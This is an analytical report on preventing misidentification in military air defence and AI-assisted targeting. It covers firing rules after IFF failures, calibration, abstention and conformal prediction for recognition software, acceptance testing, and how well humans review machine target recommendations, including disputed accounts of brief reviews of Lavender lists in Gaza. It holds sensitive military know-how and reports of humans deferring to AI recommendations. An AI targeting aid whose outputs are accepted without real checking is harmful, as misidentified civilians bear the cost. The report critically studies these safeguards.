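### Rules that tighten when a source fails

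A warning light helps only if the crew acts on it. A degraded-mode rule sets out in advance what changes when a source fails, and the software applies the rule as soon as the health status changes. The table gives an example.

| Condition of the equipment | What a missing friendly reply counts for | What the crew needs before firing |
|---|---|---|
| IFF and data link healthy | Some evidence of a threat | At least one other sign of an attack, such as a missile's speed and height |
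| IFF faulty, data link healthy | Nothing | Two other signs from separate sensors, and no friendly position report nearby |
| Both faulty, or their condition unknown | Nothing | The same two signs, and the carrier's confirmation that it has no aircraft there |

The middle column matters most. Under a rule like this, the "unknown" label on the two F/A-18s would have meant only that the ship could not identify them. The crew would have needed real signs of a missile, and speed might have been one. An F/A-18 about to land flies at roughly 70 metres per second, while a typical subsonic anti-ship missile flies at 250 or more. Public accounts do not give the speeds the Gettysburg's crew saw, so how much this would have helped is uncertain.

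The rule should also tighten automatically, because people are slow to report a failure during a fight and may hope that the next restart will fix it. The commander can relax the rule if the danger justifies it, but must do so deliberately.

### Interlocks on friendly replies

An interlock could block missile launches against any track with a fresh, valid friendly reply. If it had relied on the Gettysburg's own IFF, it might not have worked that night, because the ship was failing to display or match such replies. The interlock would need to accept a friendly identification from any station in the group. A blue track on the strike group's display would then have blocked the cruiser's launch even though the cruiser's own screen showed an unknown.

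Such a veto could also protect a real missile, because the system might attach a jet's reply to a missile flying close by, or an enemy might learn to imitate the reply. The veto should therefore ignore replies more than a few seconds old and let two people override it together, for instance when they can see both a jet and a missile where the computer shows one track. It would not protect an airliner, which cannot send the encrypted reply, so a civilian code should trigger a separate hold until somebody has checked the track's path and altitude.

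An equipment fault can accidentally prevent the kind of harm an interlock is meant to prevent. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but the missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

### A cease-fire call that reaches everyone

The call "Stop shooting at us" went out by voice and depended on the right person hearing and understanding it. A dedicated signal could work in four steps:

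1. Anyone who suspects a false engagement presses a guarded switch or says one code word, without first asking permission.
2. The signal goes out over the data link and a reserved voice channel, so that it still gets through if one of them is down.
3. Every firing station shows the same alarm and blocks new launches at the tracks in question. Each operator has to acknowledge it.
4. The commander either confirms the order or releases the block within a few seconds.

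In American air-defence procedure, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also tells the crew to destroy those missiles if it can. Someone who sees a missile turning towards a friendly jet needs "hold fire", so the signal should mean that order without relying on the person to remember the difference.

Crews should practise with the signal and measure the time from the call to the last acknowledgement, which should be far less than five minutes. The signal would also need authentication so that an enemy could not use it to disarm a fleet. Even then, the signal would be of little use to a crew that doesn't see the attack coming. TWZ points out that the F-15E crews may have had no warning if the Kuwaiti pilot fired heat-seeking missiles, although a call after the first hit might still have saved the other two jets.

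### When the track really is a missile

All these measures can delay a shot the ship needs to take. A ship's radar may not detect a sea-skimming missile until it is about 25 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 250 metres per second, the missile arrives 100 seconds later. If the crew spends 40 seconds confirming that the carrier has no aircraft there, it may not have time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses.

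Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty jets are returning with two enemy missiles among them, and a fault hides the replies of ten jets. A crew that fires at every silent track engages both missiles and ten of its own jets. A stricter crew fires only at silent tracks that also have a missile's speed and height. Suppose that this rule makes it overlook one missile in ten and mistake one silent jet in 50 for a missile. On average, it fires at 0.2 of its own jets instead of ten, but it leaves 0.2 missiles unengaged. The chance that at least one missile gets through the ship's outer defence is then about one in five.

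Few captains would accept losing ten jets, but a one-in-five risk is not small either. Iraq's attack on the USS Stark in 1987 killed 37 sailors, while all eight people in the four American jets shot down by the Gettysburg and over Kuwait survived. A captain who compared only those deaths might think the looser rule is better than it is. But aircrews can't always eject, airliner passengers never can, and the group needs its jets to stop the next attack. The threshold rule from earlier in this report can describe this trade-off but can't remove it.

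Commanders can make the trade-off less severe by using defences that don't require a decision to kill. When a track is unidentified, a ship can launch decoys and jam missile guidance with little risk to a friendly pilot, and keep short-range guns ready in case the track continues to close. These defences give commanders more time to identify the track, but they work late and sometimes fail, so it is still unsafe to wait indefinitely.

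A strike group can also apply the tighter rule to only part of the sky, by reserving a corridor for returning jets and allowing more freedom to fire elsewhere. An enemy who learns the route may send a missile along it, so the group has to change it often and make sure every ship receives the new plan. If a ship's IFF and data link both keep failing, the safest choice may be to hand command of the group's air defence to another ship until technicians fix them. The Gettysburg's faults had lasted for weeks before the night of the strikes, which was long enough to consider such a transfer.

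## Testing recognition software and letting it abstain

Image-recognition software can misidentify an object even when all the equipment works, because it learned from pictures that differ from those the sensor now produces. Testing can expose many of these errors before anyone relies on the software. A rule that sends doubtful cases to a person can catch some of the others.

### From an image to a score

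The software receives an image as a grid of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. A neural network, a program whose internal values developers have adjusted until its output matches labelled examples, computes a number for each label it can assign. A formula called softmax then turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total.

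Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for "missile launcher", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bus". Raising e to each number gives about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so "missile launcher" gets a score of 0.90. The formula doesn't compare this score with how often the software is right, so it may not mean a 90 percent chance that the object is a missile launcher. Because the scores must add up to 1 across the known labels, the software would also score a tractor as some mixture of launcher, truck and bus.

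### Calibration

Software is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. To check this, testers run the software on labelled images it has not seen before, group the results by score and count the correct labels in each group. This table shows an invented test with 1,000 images.

| Score of the top label | Images | Average score | Correct |
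|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 400 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.93 | 85% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 74% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 120 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Below 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 45% |

This software is overconfident at every score level. An operator who sees a score of 0.93 should expect the label to be right about 85 percent of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy weighted by the number of images at each level, is 7 percentage points. This figure holds only for a similar mix of objects, because how common each type of object is affects how many labels are correct.

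A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant that engineers choose using labelled images. Dividing by 2 in the launcher example lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.68 without changing the label. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to three networks that classified drone images. Temperature scaling lowered the scores of one network and raised those of the other two, so engineers can't assume that software is always overconfident.

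Calibration is harder to measure when the software must first find objects in a wide scene. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that an object the software misses has no confidence score. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, shows that the measured error also depends on whether engineers average over images or over detections. A supplier that calls its product "well calibrated" should therefore have to explain how it handled missed objects and averaged the error.

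### When the background gives the answer

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Researchers have tested SAR recognition software for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99 percent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of each image, including the vehicle, and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these images still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers had reported similar shortcuts in MSTAR since 2004.

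*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and more varied dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on the two simplest scenes and tested them on the other three.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on new images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
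| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network was more accurate in new scenes without the background, which had been causing errors. But it was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so removing the background is not enough. A network already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. When the nearest training images of those ten were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network recognised them only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. It mislabelled about 90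 percent of their images as one of the other 30 types.

An armed force could easily create this problem by photographing enemy vehicles from every angle and local vans from only a few. The software might then mistake a van seen from an unfamiliar angle for a military vehicle. Shaya's angle experiments used only civilian vehicles and one network design, so the size of this effect in military systems is unknown.

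Other failures are easy to foresee. Rain, dust or a tree can hide the part of a vehicle that distinguishes it. A mobile crane can resemble a launcher from above. A decoy has the shape the software has learned to recognise, so a high score is no evidence that the object is real. A decoy parked in a village may draw an attack there. Camouflage can make a real launcher look like something else, causing a missed engagement.

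### Emblems the software may never have learned

In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* warned that targeting software may not recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, or the logos of aid groups. According to the article, these markings "appear to be absent from training sets", and the Pentagon has no specific requirement to test for them. The article proposes pass-or-fail tests, which the software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present.

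The claim about training sets is plausible but unproven, since the article names no dataset and armed forces rarely publish theirs. The research dataset in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) fits the claim, with 18 vehicle classes that include tanks, artillery and a military truck but no ambulance. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) note in *A next-generation protective emblem* that medics also use two of the listed vehicles, the Fuchs and the Boxer. Software could therefore identify every Boxer correctly and still flag a Boxer ambulance as a military target.

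The claim about the Pentagon's rules matches the 2023 text of its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing and legal review but sets no test for emblems, though test plans for particular systems may include one. The article cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, but the American duty rests on customary law. It also calls any intentional attack on people or objects bearing the emblems a war crime, but the statute of the International Criminal Court limits that crime to attacks on people and objects that use the emblems in conformity with international law. An aid group's logo does not have the same legal status as the emblems, although the protocol protects relief workers.

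The article is weakest on past strikes. It describes a "very real possibility" that algorithms flagged the cars in Kabul in 2021 and in Lebanon in 2023, but concedes that outsiders cannot know. The public findings on Kabul describe people misreading video. The article also credits the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) with exploring a next-generation emblem. Hinck and colleagues proposed an emblem under that name, but they mostly work at German armed forces institutions, and their article says that it does not necessarily reflect the ICRC's views. The ICRC's own digital emblem, presented as a prototype in July 2026, marks servers and networks, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

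An emblem test is still worth running, because it is cheap and a failure would be hard to excuse. But it would protect few people at night, because an ordinary painted emblem shows up only in visible light. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen workers in April 2024, Israel's military said the drone's camera could not pick up the group's logos in the dark. Hinck and colleagues propose adding radio and radar signals that weapons could detect from far away. That would require international agreement, and they warn that armies could misuse the signals or tamper with the training data.

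Painted emblems can also be misused. In March 2026, Iran reported that it had marked more than 120 museums and several historic buildings with the Blue Shield, the emblem for cultural property. RFE/RL's *Iran Deploys 'Blue Shields' Amid US-Israeli Strikes* notes that nobody verifies whether such buildings are free of military use. When the software detects an emblem, it should therefore withhold its recommendation and call a person, who can look into possible misuse. It should not treat the absence of an emblem as evidence of a military target, because most civilians carry none.

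### Setting a limit for abstention

Abstention is a recognition system's refusal to classify a case it is too uncertain about. A force can set it up in four steps:

1. Run the software on labelled images from the conditions in which the force expects to use it.
2. For several possible score limits, record the share of cases the software would decide and the error rate among those cases.
3. Choose a limit that keeps the error rate acceptable without referring more cases than people can examine.
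4. In use, send every case below the limit to a person.

Applied to the 1,000 images in the calibration table, the second step gives these results:

| Score limit | Share decided by the software | Wrong labels | Error rate among decided cases | Cases for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 198 | 19.8% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 92% | 154 | 16.7% | 80 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 106 | 13.3% | 200 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 54 | 9.0% | 400 |
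| 0.95 | 40% | 24 | 6.0% | 600 |

Engineers plot the fourth column against the second. If the curve falls steeply as the software decides fewer cases, low scores identify errors well. A flat curve means that the score is a poor guide to errors and that abstention will mostly create work. If the limit is so strict that the software decides nothing, its error rate is undefined, and *ShiftGuard* (2026) never records it as zero.

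A force that wants an error rate below 10 percent could choose a limit of 0.90. If a person needs one minute per image, reviewing the 400 referrals takes six hours and 40 minutes. That is manageable for a planned target list but not for a crew under attack, so the force also has to decide what to do when nobody is free to review an image. The safest rule is to treat the object as unidentified and rely on other evidence.

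A score limit cannot catch errors with high scores, and 24 such errors remain at the strictest limit in the table. There may be many more in unfamiliar conditions. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls changes in conditions a critical but underexplored problem for abstention.

Shaya suggests a second trigger that does not depend on the score. The system has the angle of each image, so it can compare it with that of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. A force could also refer images that involve snow, a new camera or a type of terrain missing from the tests. Shaya describes the misnamed vehicles as confident identifications, but the published results count labels without giving scores, so it is unclear how many a score limit would have caught.

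### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Instead of one label, software can give a set of labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90 percent. The method, conformal prediction, works with any classifier and needs a batch of labelled images that played no part in training. With 99 such images, the simplest version goes as follows:

1. For each image, subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A high result means that the software found the truth implausible.
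2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n images and a tolerated error rate of α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, keep every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th result is 0.70, the software keeps every label with a score of at least 0.30. If an image scores 0.50 for "launcher", 0.40 for "bus" and 0.10 for "truck", the set contains "launcher" and "bus", and a person has to check the image. A person should also check the image if the set is empty, which can happen when no label scores at least 0.30.

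Pourkamali-Anaraki tested the method on drone images of seven kinds of event, including fires, floods and traffic collisions, using 386 images for training, 261 for setting the limit and 112 for testing. With the smallest network and a 90 percent target, the simplest version gave sets averaging 1.75 labels, which included the right label 91 percent of the time on average. One image of a crash in fiery light received both "fire" and "traffic collision", which is a sensible reason to ask a person. Across 50 random divisions of the images, the rate sometimes fell to about 83 percent, so the result of one small test can be noticeably above or below the guarantee.

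The guarantee depends on new images coming from the same conditions as the labelled batch, and it can fail badly when they don't. In a medical study, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models for predicting kidney disease were meant to produce sets that contained the right answer 90 percent of the time. Four met that target on patients from the original dataset. On patients from another dataset, each model's sets contained the right answer less than 25 percent of the time, and nothing in the sets indicated that the guarantee no longer applied.

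*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that the guarantee can also fail if the mix of classes changes, and that even when it holds, it doesn't cover each class separately. If 5 percent of the vehicles are ambulances, the software could leave "ambulance" out of the set every time and still be right for 95 percent of all vehicles. A version described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets a separate limit for each class. A 99 percent guarantee for ambulances then requires at least 99 labelled ambulance images. With fewer, the software would have to include "ambulance" in every set.

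Differences between regions cause similar problems. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method designed to handle these differences, using satellite images with 62 possible labels. For each image, the method gives a set of labels that should include the correct one 90 percent of the time. It came close overall, at 88.6 percent, but did worse in Asia and Europe, and the typical set contained about seven labels. A set that includes both "hospital" and "military facility" is useful only as a reason to investigate.

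*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) calculates a limit for each region and keeps a label if any region's limit would keep it. In simulations, the resulting sets included the correct label as often as required in the hardest region, while sets based on a single region's limit often fell far short. The sets are usually larger, though, and the method still can't account for a region with no labelled images.

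### What an acceptance test should contain

Before a force accepts recognition software, people independent of the developer should test it on images the developer has never had. These images should show different vehicles and places from those in the training data. Randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets is not enough, because two pictures of the same truck from nearly the same angle are close to duplicates, and one can end up in each set.

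The results should give separate error rates for civilian classes, especially the share of buses, ambulances and other civilian vehicles that the software labels as military. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged civilian and military vehicles into one class. That was reasonable for testing whether software can find vehicles, but even a perfect score would not show that it can tell a bus from a tank. The civilian images should also include difficult cases, such as cranes, fuel tankers and ambulances on military chassis.

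The test should cover each region and season where the force plans to use the software, with separate results for each. An average over summer and winter can hide failures in snow. Targeting software needs at least as much care as civilian satellite maps, for which *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) recommends checking in advance whether a new area resembles the training data, then running the whole system on a few sample areas, including some that this check has flagged.

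Testers should also make the task harder. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP* covers parts of vehicles in five ways and measures how accuracy changes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) supplements clean public pictures with video frames from Ukraine and images from a field campaign with bad weather, camouflage and small objects. Another easy check is to blank out the vehicle. If the software can still name it, the high score on the main test comes partly from the background.

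Companies' own limits on military use of their models do not replace such a test. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that these "red lines" set a very low bar because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. Software that only recommends targets may comply with these limits and still mislabel ambulances.

### Showing that a grave error is rare

Testing software on a few hundred images can reveal common errors but provides little information about rare ones. *SAMChat* (2025), on software that looks for missile sites in satellite images, used 100 additional civilian images to check for false alarms. Software with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would make no mistakes on 100 such images about one time in 20 (0.97 to the power of 100). A perfect score therefore supports only the claim that the rate is probably below 3 percent. At a 3 percent rate,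 software that examined 10,000 civilian sites a day would raise about 300 false alarms a day.

As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below p takes about 3/p independent cases without an error. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 cases, or about 47,000 if one error occurs. Video frames of the same bus are not independent, so 30,000 frames of the same 50 school buses are much closer to 50 cases.

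Few forces could collect images of 30,000 different ambulances in every region and season. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but they differ from real ones, so good results on them are weaker evidence. Testers can also search for the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. This finds faults faster than random sampling but does not measure how often they will occur. When a force can't show that a grave error is rare enough, it should not count the software's label as positive identification.

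### Retesting and monitoring in use

An update can lower the overall error rate while making a dangerous error more common. For example, a new version might cut the overall rate from 6 to 5 percent but mislabel four buses in 100 instead of one. After every update, the force should repeat the full test, including all the images that fooled earlier versions, and set the score limit again, because a score of 0.9 may no longer mean the same thing. It should also retest when the camera or flying height changes, even if the software is unchanged.

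During use, the system should record each image, label, score and software version, along with the weather and viewing angle. A sudden change in how often it refers cases to a person may mean that conditions have changed. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the software is still accurate, because it can give high scores to wrong labels.

The force therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases the software decided. Suppose the acceptance test found a 6 percent error rate and staff check 200 of these cases a day. They should find about 12 errors. If they raise an alarm at 20 errors, they will have a false alarm on roughly one day in 50. If the true error rate doubles, they will raise the alarm on more than four days in five. After an alarm, the software should refer every case to a person until testers have found the cause.

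These checks need evidence that does not come from the software or the same image, such as a ground report or a picture from another sensor. In war, staff often can't get this evidence, especially once a strike has destroyed the vehicle. They should count such cases as unknown, because counting them as correct would make the error rate look lower as the force carried out more strikes.

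## Human review of machine recommendations

Armed forces usually promise that a person will check whatever their software recommends. A decision-support system gathers data or recommends targets or actions, but a person decides and can, in principle, stop any wrong recommendation. However, that person may have only seconds to review it, no evidence beyond what the software supplies, or strong reasons to agree.

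### What an approval adds

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a person must approve each one before it goes on the final list. A reviewer who has half an hour per case and can open the original intelligence might reject 80 of the wrong targets and 45 of the right ones. Of the 875 that remain, 20 are wrong, or 2.3 percent. A reviewer who has 20 seconds per case and sees only the system's summary might reject ten wrong targets and nine right ones. Of the 981 that remain, 90 are wrong, or 9.2 percent, which is barely better than the 10 percent with no review.

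Reviewers run short of time because software produces recommendations much faster than people can check them. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours in the early phases of recent operations, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At 1,000 targets an hour, spending 20 minutes on each would take about 333 reviewers working at once.

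Extra time helps little if the reviewer has only the system's summary to look at. The summary will normally support the system's recommendation because both come from the same data, so the reviewer and the software will make correlated errors. Woodcock and Dorsey add that a polished interface makes it hard to see how good the data are and where they came from.

Procedures often add pressure to accept the machine's recommendation. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer will tend to approve. A reviewer may also be blamed for letting an attacker escape after wrongly rejecting a target, but can blame the machine after wrongly approving one.

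People don't necessarily do better without the system. Woodcock and Dorsey object to asking only whether a system makes fewer mistakes than a person, because the person and the system produce the outcome together. It is more useful to compare people who have the system with people who don't, both when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested how 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point responded to advice about identifying aircraft. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

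Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the experiment described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers machine advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

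| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong machine advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong machine advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials only (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct machine advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The second row is the better measure of automation bias because it includes only trials where the advice was wrong. In those trials, cadets followed the advice about one time in 12, and members of the public nearly one time in five.

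The cadets' advantage may come from when they were surveyed rather than from their military education. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap does not matter much because the aircraft task was the same and the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the tools that appeared in those three years.

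The practice scores are a bigger problem, because the public's 52 percent is hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have been incomplete. Knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the argument that AI education protected the cadets.

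The experiment probably also understates how often an officer on duty would follow a wrong recommendation. About half of the advice was wrong, whereas a system in service should be right most of the time. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

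### Did both groups reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was equally common in the two groups, at about 45 percent of all trials, and far more common than automation bias. The figure probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. Only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so people left their answers unchanged in nearly nine out of ten of those. Many of them must have had the right answer already.

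The number of trials also suggests that the analysis includes trials in which the machine agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received machine advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the machine agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice.

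Equal percentages therefore don't show equal aversion. The cadets probably had fewer wrong answers to correct, since they had scored much higher in practice. The measure also cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, although the ship's system had given the crew accurate readings but had not advised them to hold fire. The study is much more informative about people following bad advice than about people rejecting good advice.

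### An instant aid and a delayed one

The decisions were much faster in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone and had two and a half seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. An aiming mark over the object turned red if the software classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers told participants that the software was imperfect and that they should judge for themselves.

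In half the blocks, the colour appeared immediately and was right 78 percent of the time. In the others, it appeared roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 percent of the time. When the colour was right, participants averaged 87 percent accuracy with the instant aid and 90 percent with the delayed one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2 percent with the instant aid and 61.1 percent with the delayed one.

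Baker and colleagues conclude that an instant cue produces "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own impression first. This is plausible, but the faster aid was also less reliable, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing. If people trusted the more reliable aid more, as would normally be expected, the true effect of the delay could be larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller, because the misleading cues appeared over different objects in the two conditions, and some objects may have been harder to recognise. The paper is also inconsistent about its method, describing all the blocks as high-workload in one place and half of them as low-workload in another.

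The researchers then simulated teams by combining the participants' recorded answers. Eight-person teams reached 74 percent accuracy when the instant aid was wrong and 100 percent when the delayed aid was wrong. The simulations produced more than 11 million team decisions, but all of them used answers from the same 17 people. At 90 percent reliability, the delayed aid would give only about 15 misleading cues across 150 objects.

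The 100 percent figure is also surprisingly high. If eight people were each independently right 61 percent of the time, a majority vote would be right about 73 percent of the time, with ties split evenly. The rest of the gain must come from something else, perhaps how the simulation weighted fast and slow answers. A commander shouldn't expect eight reviewers to eliminate errors just because the software waits a second. The results with the instant aid suggest that adding reviewers helps less when they all see the same wrong cue before they've had time to look.

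### Mixed findings on time pressure

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people follow machines more often when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. After a two-week break, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI system. In each round, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

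The AI improved the experts' overall performance and offset some of the harm from time pressure. It also led to automation bias, in which an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong estimate from the AI, at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of which found that people relied more on automation under time pressure and the other that they relied on it less. The effect may depend on the task. A person who has no time to examine an image may accept the machine's label, while a person who can judge the image at a glance may not bother to read the label. Commanders should therefore measure the effect of time pressure in the task their own staff perform.

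For numerical estimates, they could use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

If an analyst thinks ten civilians are in a building, the software estimates two and the analyst settles on six, the weight given to the software's estimate is (6 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the software, and 1 means the analyst adopted its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which the weight was 0.54 for family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

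An analyst whose weight stays close to 1 over 100 cases is probably copying the software. That may be reasonable if the software is much more accurate than the analyst, but then the analyst's approval should not count as a separate check.

### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has published some error data from trials in which software proposed ways to attack simulated targets. The trials tested whether the plans would work but not whether the targets were correctly identified, and a workable plan can still hit a school that was mistaken for a military target.

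According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), software in the DASH 2 trial generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff needed about 16 minutes for three. Major General Robert Claude said not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, so spotting them would require considerable expertise.

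The official account was more favourable. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this enthusiasm with Claude's caution.

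The next trial, DASH 3, had the best published result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the plans from the best software were viable, compared with 48 percent of those from human staff, but does not explain who judged the plans or by what standard. The organisers introduced problems such as airfield closures by hand, and the simulation did not fully include weather. This omission makes the result less reassuring, because weather was the general's example of what the software had missed in DASH 2.

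DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) and Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* cover two later experiments. They describe faster work or lighter workloads but give no error rates. None of these accounts states how many bad plans the operators caught, which is needed to judge human review.

Software can produce more plans than people have time to review. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. If 97 percent of 6,000 plans were viable, 180 would not be. A person who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to read them all. A commander would see only the few that the software ranked highest, so testers need to check the ranking as well as the plans.

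### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about whether humans really review machine recommendations concerns Israel's use of two systems in Gaza. According to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps build profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps build profiles of people. GRIP (2025), a research institute in Brussels, reports that Gospel generated up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts had previously identified about 50 a year.

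In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from unnamed intelligence officers. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, early in the Gaza war the Israeli army let officers adopt the target lists generated by the Lavender system without examining the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were errors. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, the list included as many as 37,000 people at one point.

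If those accounts are accurate, the review could have caught very few mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people on a list are there by mistake, and 90 of those 100 are men. Checking that everyone on the list is male would remove ten errors and leave 90, because the check doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every machine-generated target was "not feasible at all". The size of a list of 37,000 names does not by itself explain a 20-second review. At half an hour each, the names would take 18,500 hours, which is less than three weeks' work for 100 analysts on ten-hour shifts. However, half an hour may be too little to establish that somebody is a fighter, and the officer may have been thinking of daily time pressure.

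The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. Their statement (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. Under the military's procedures, an analyst must examine Gospel's suggestions independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target and a commander must decide whether to strike. Two Israeli academics whose account appears in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly say the tools are used at a preliminary stage, before legal advisers and senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room".

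Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early claim that reviews lasted only seconds was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had decided to accept. They make this point in a footnote without setting out the evidence. If they are right, longer reviews would not have solved the problem, because a careful analyst would still have approved people under a permissive rule.

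According to the investigation, which also appeared in the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or machines. A senior officer in the target room could therefore have unknowingly treated a machine's suggestion as an analyst's finding.

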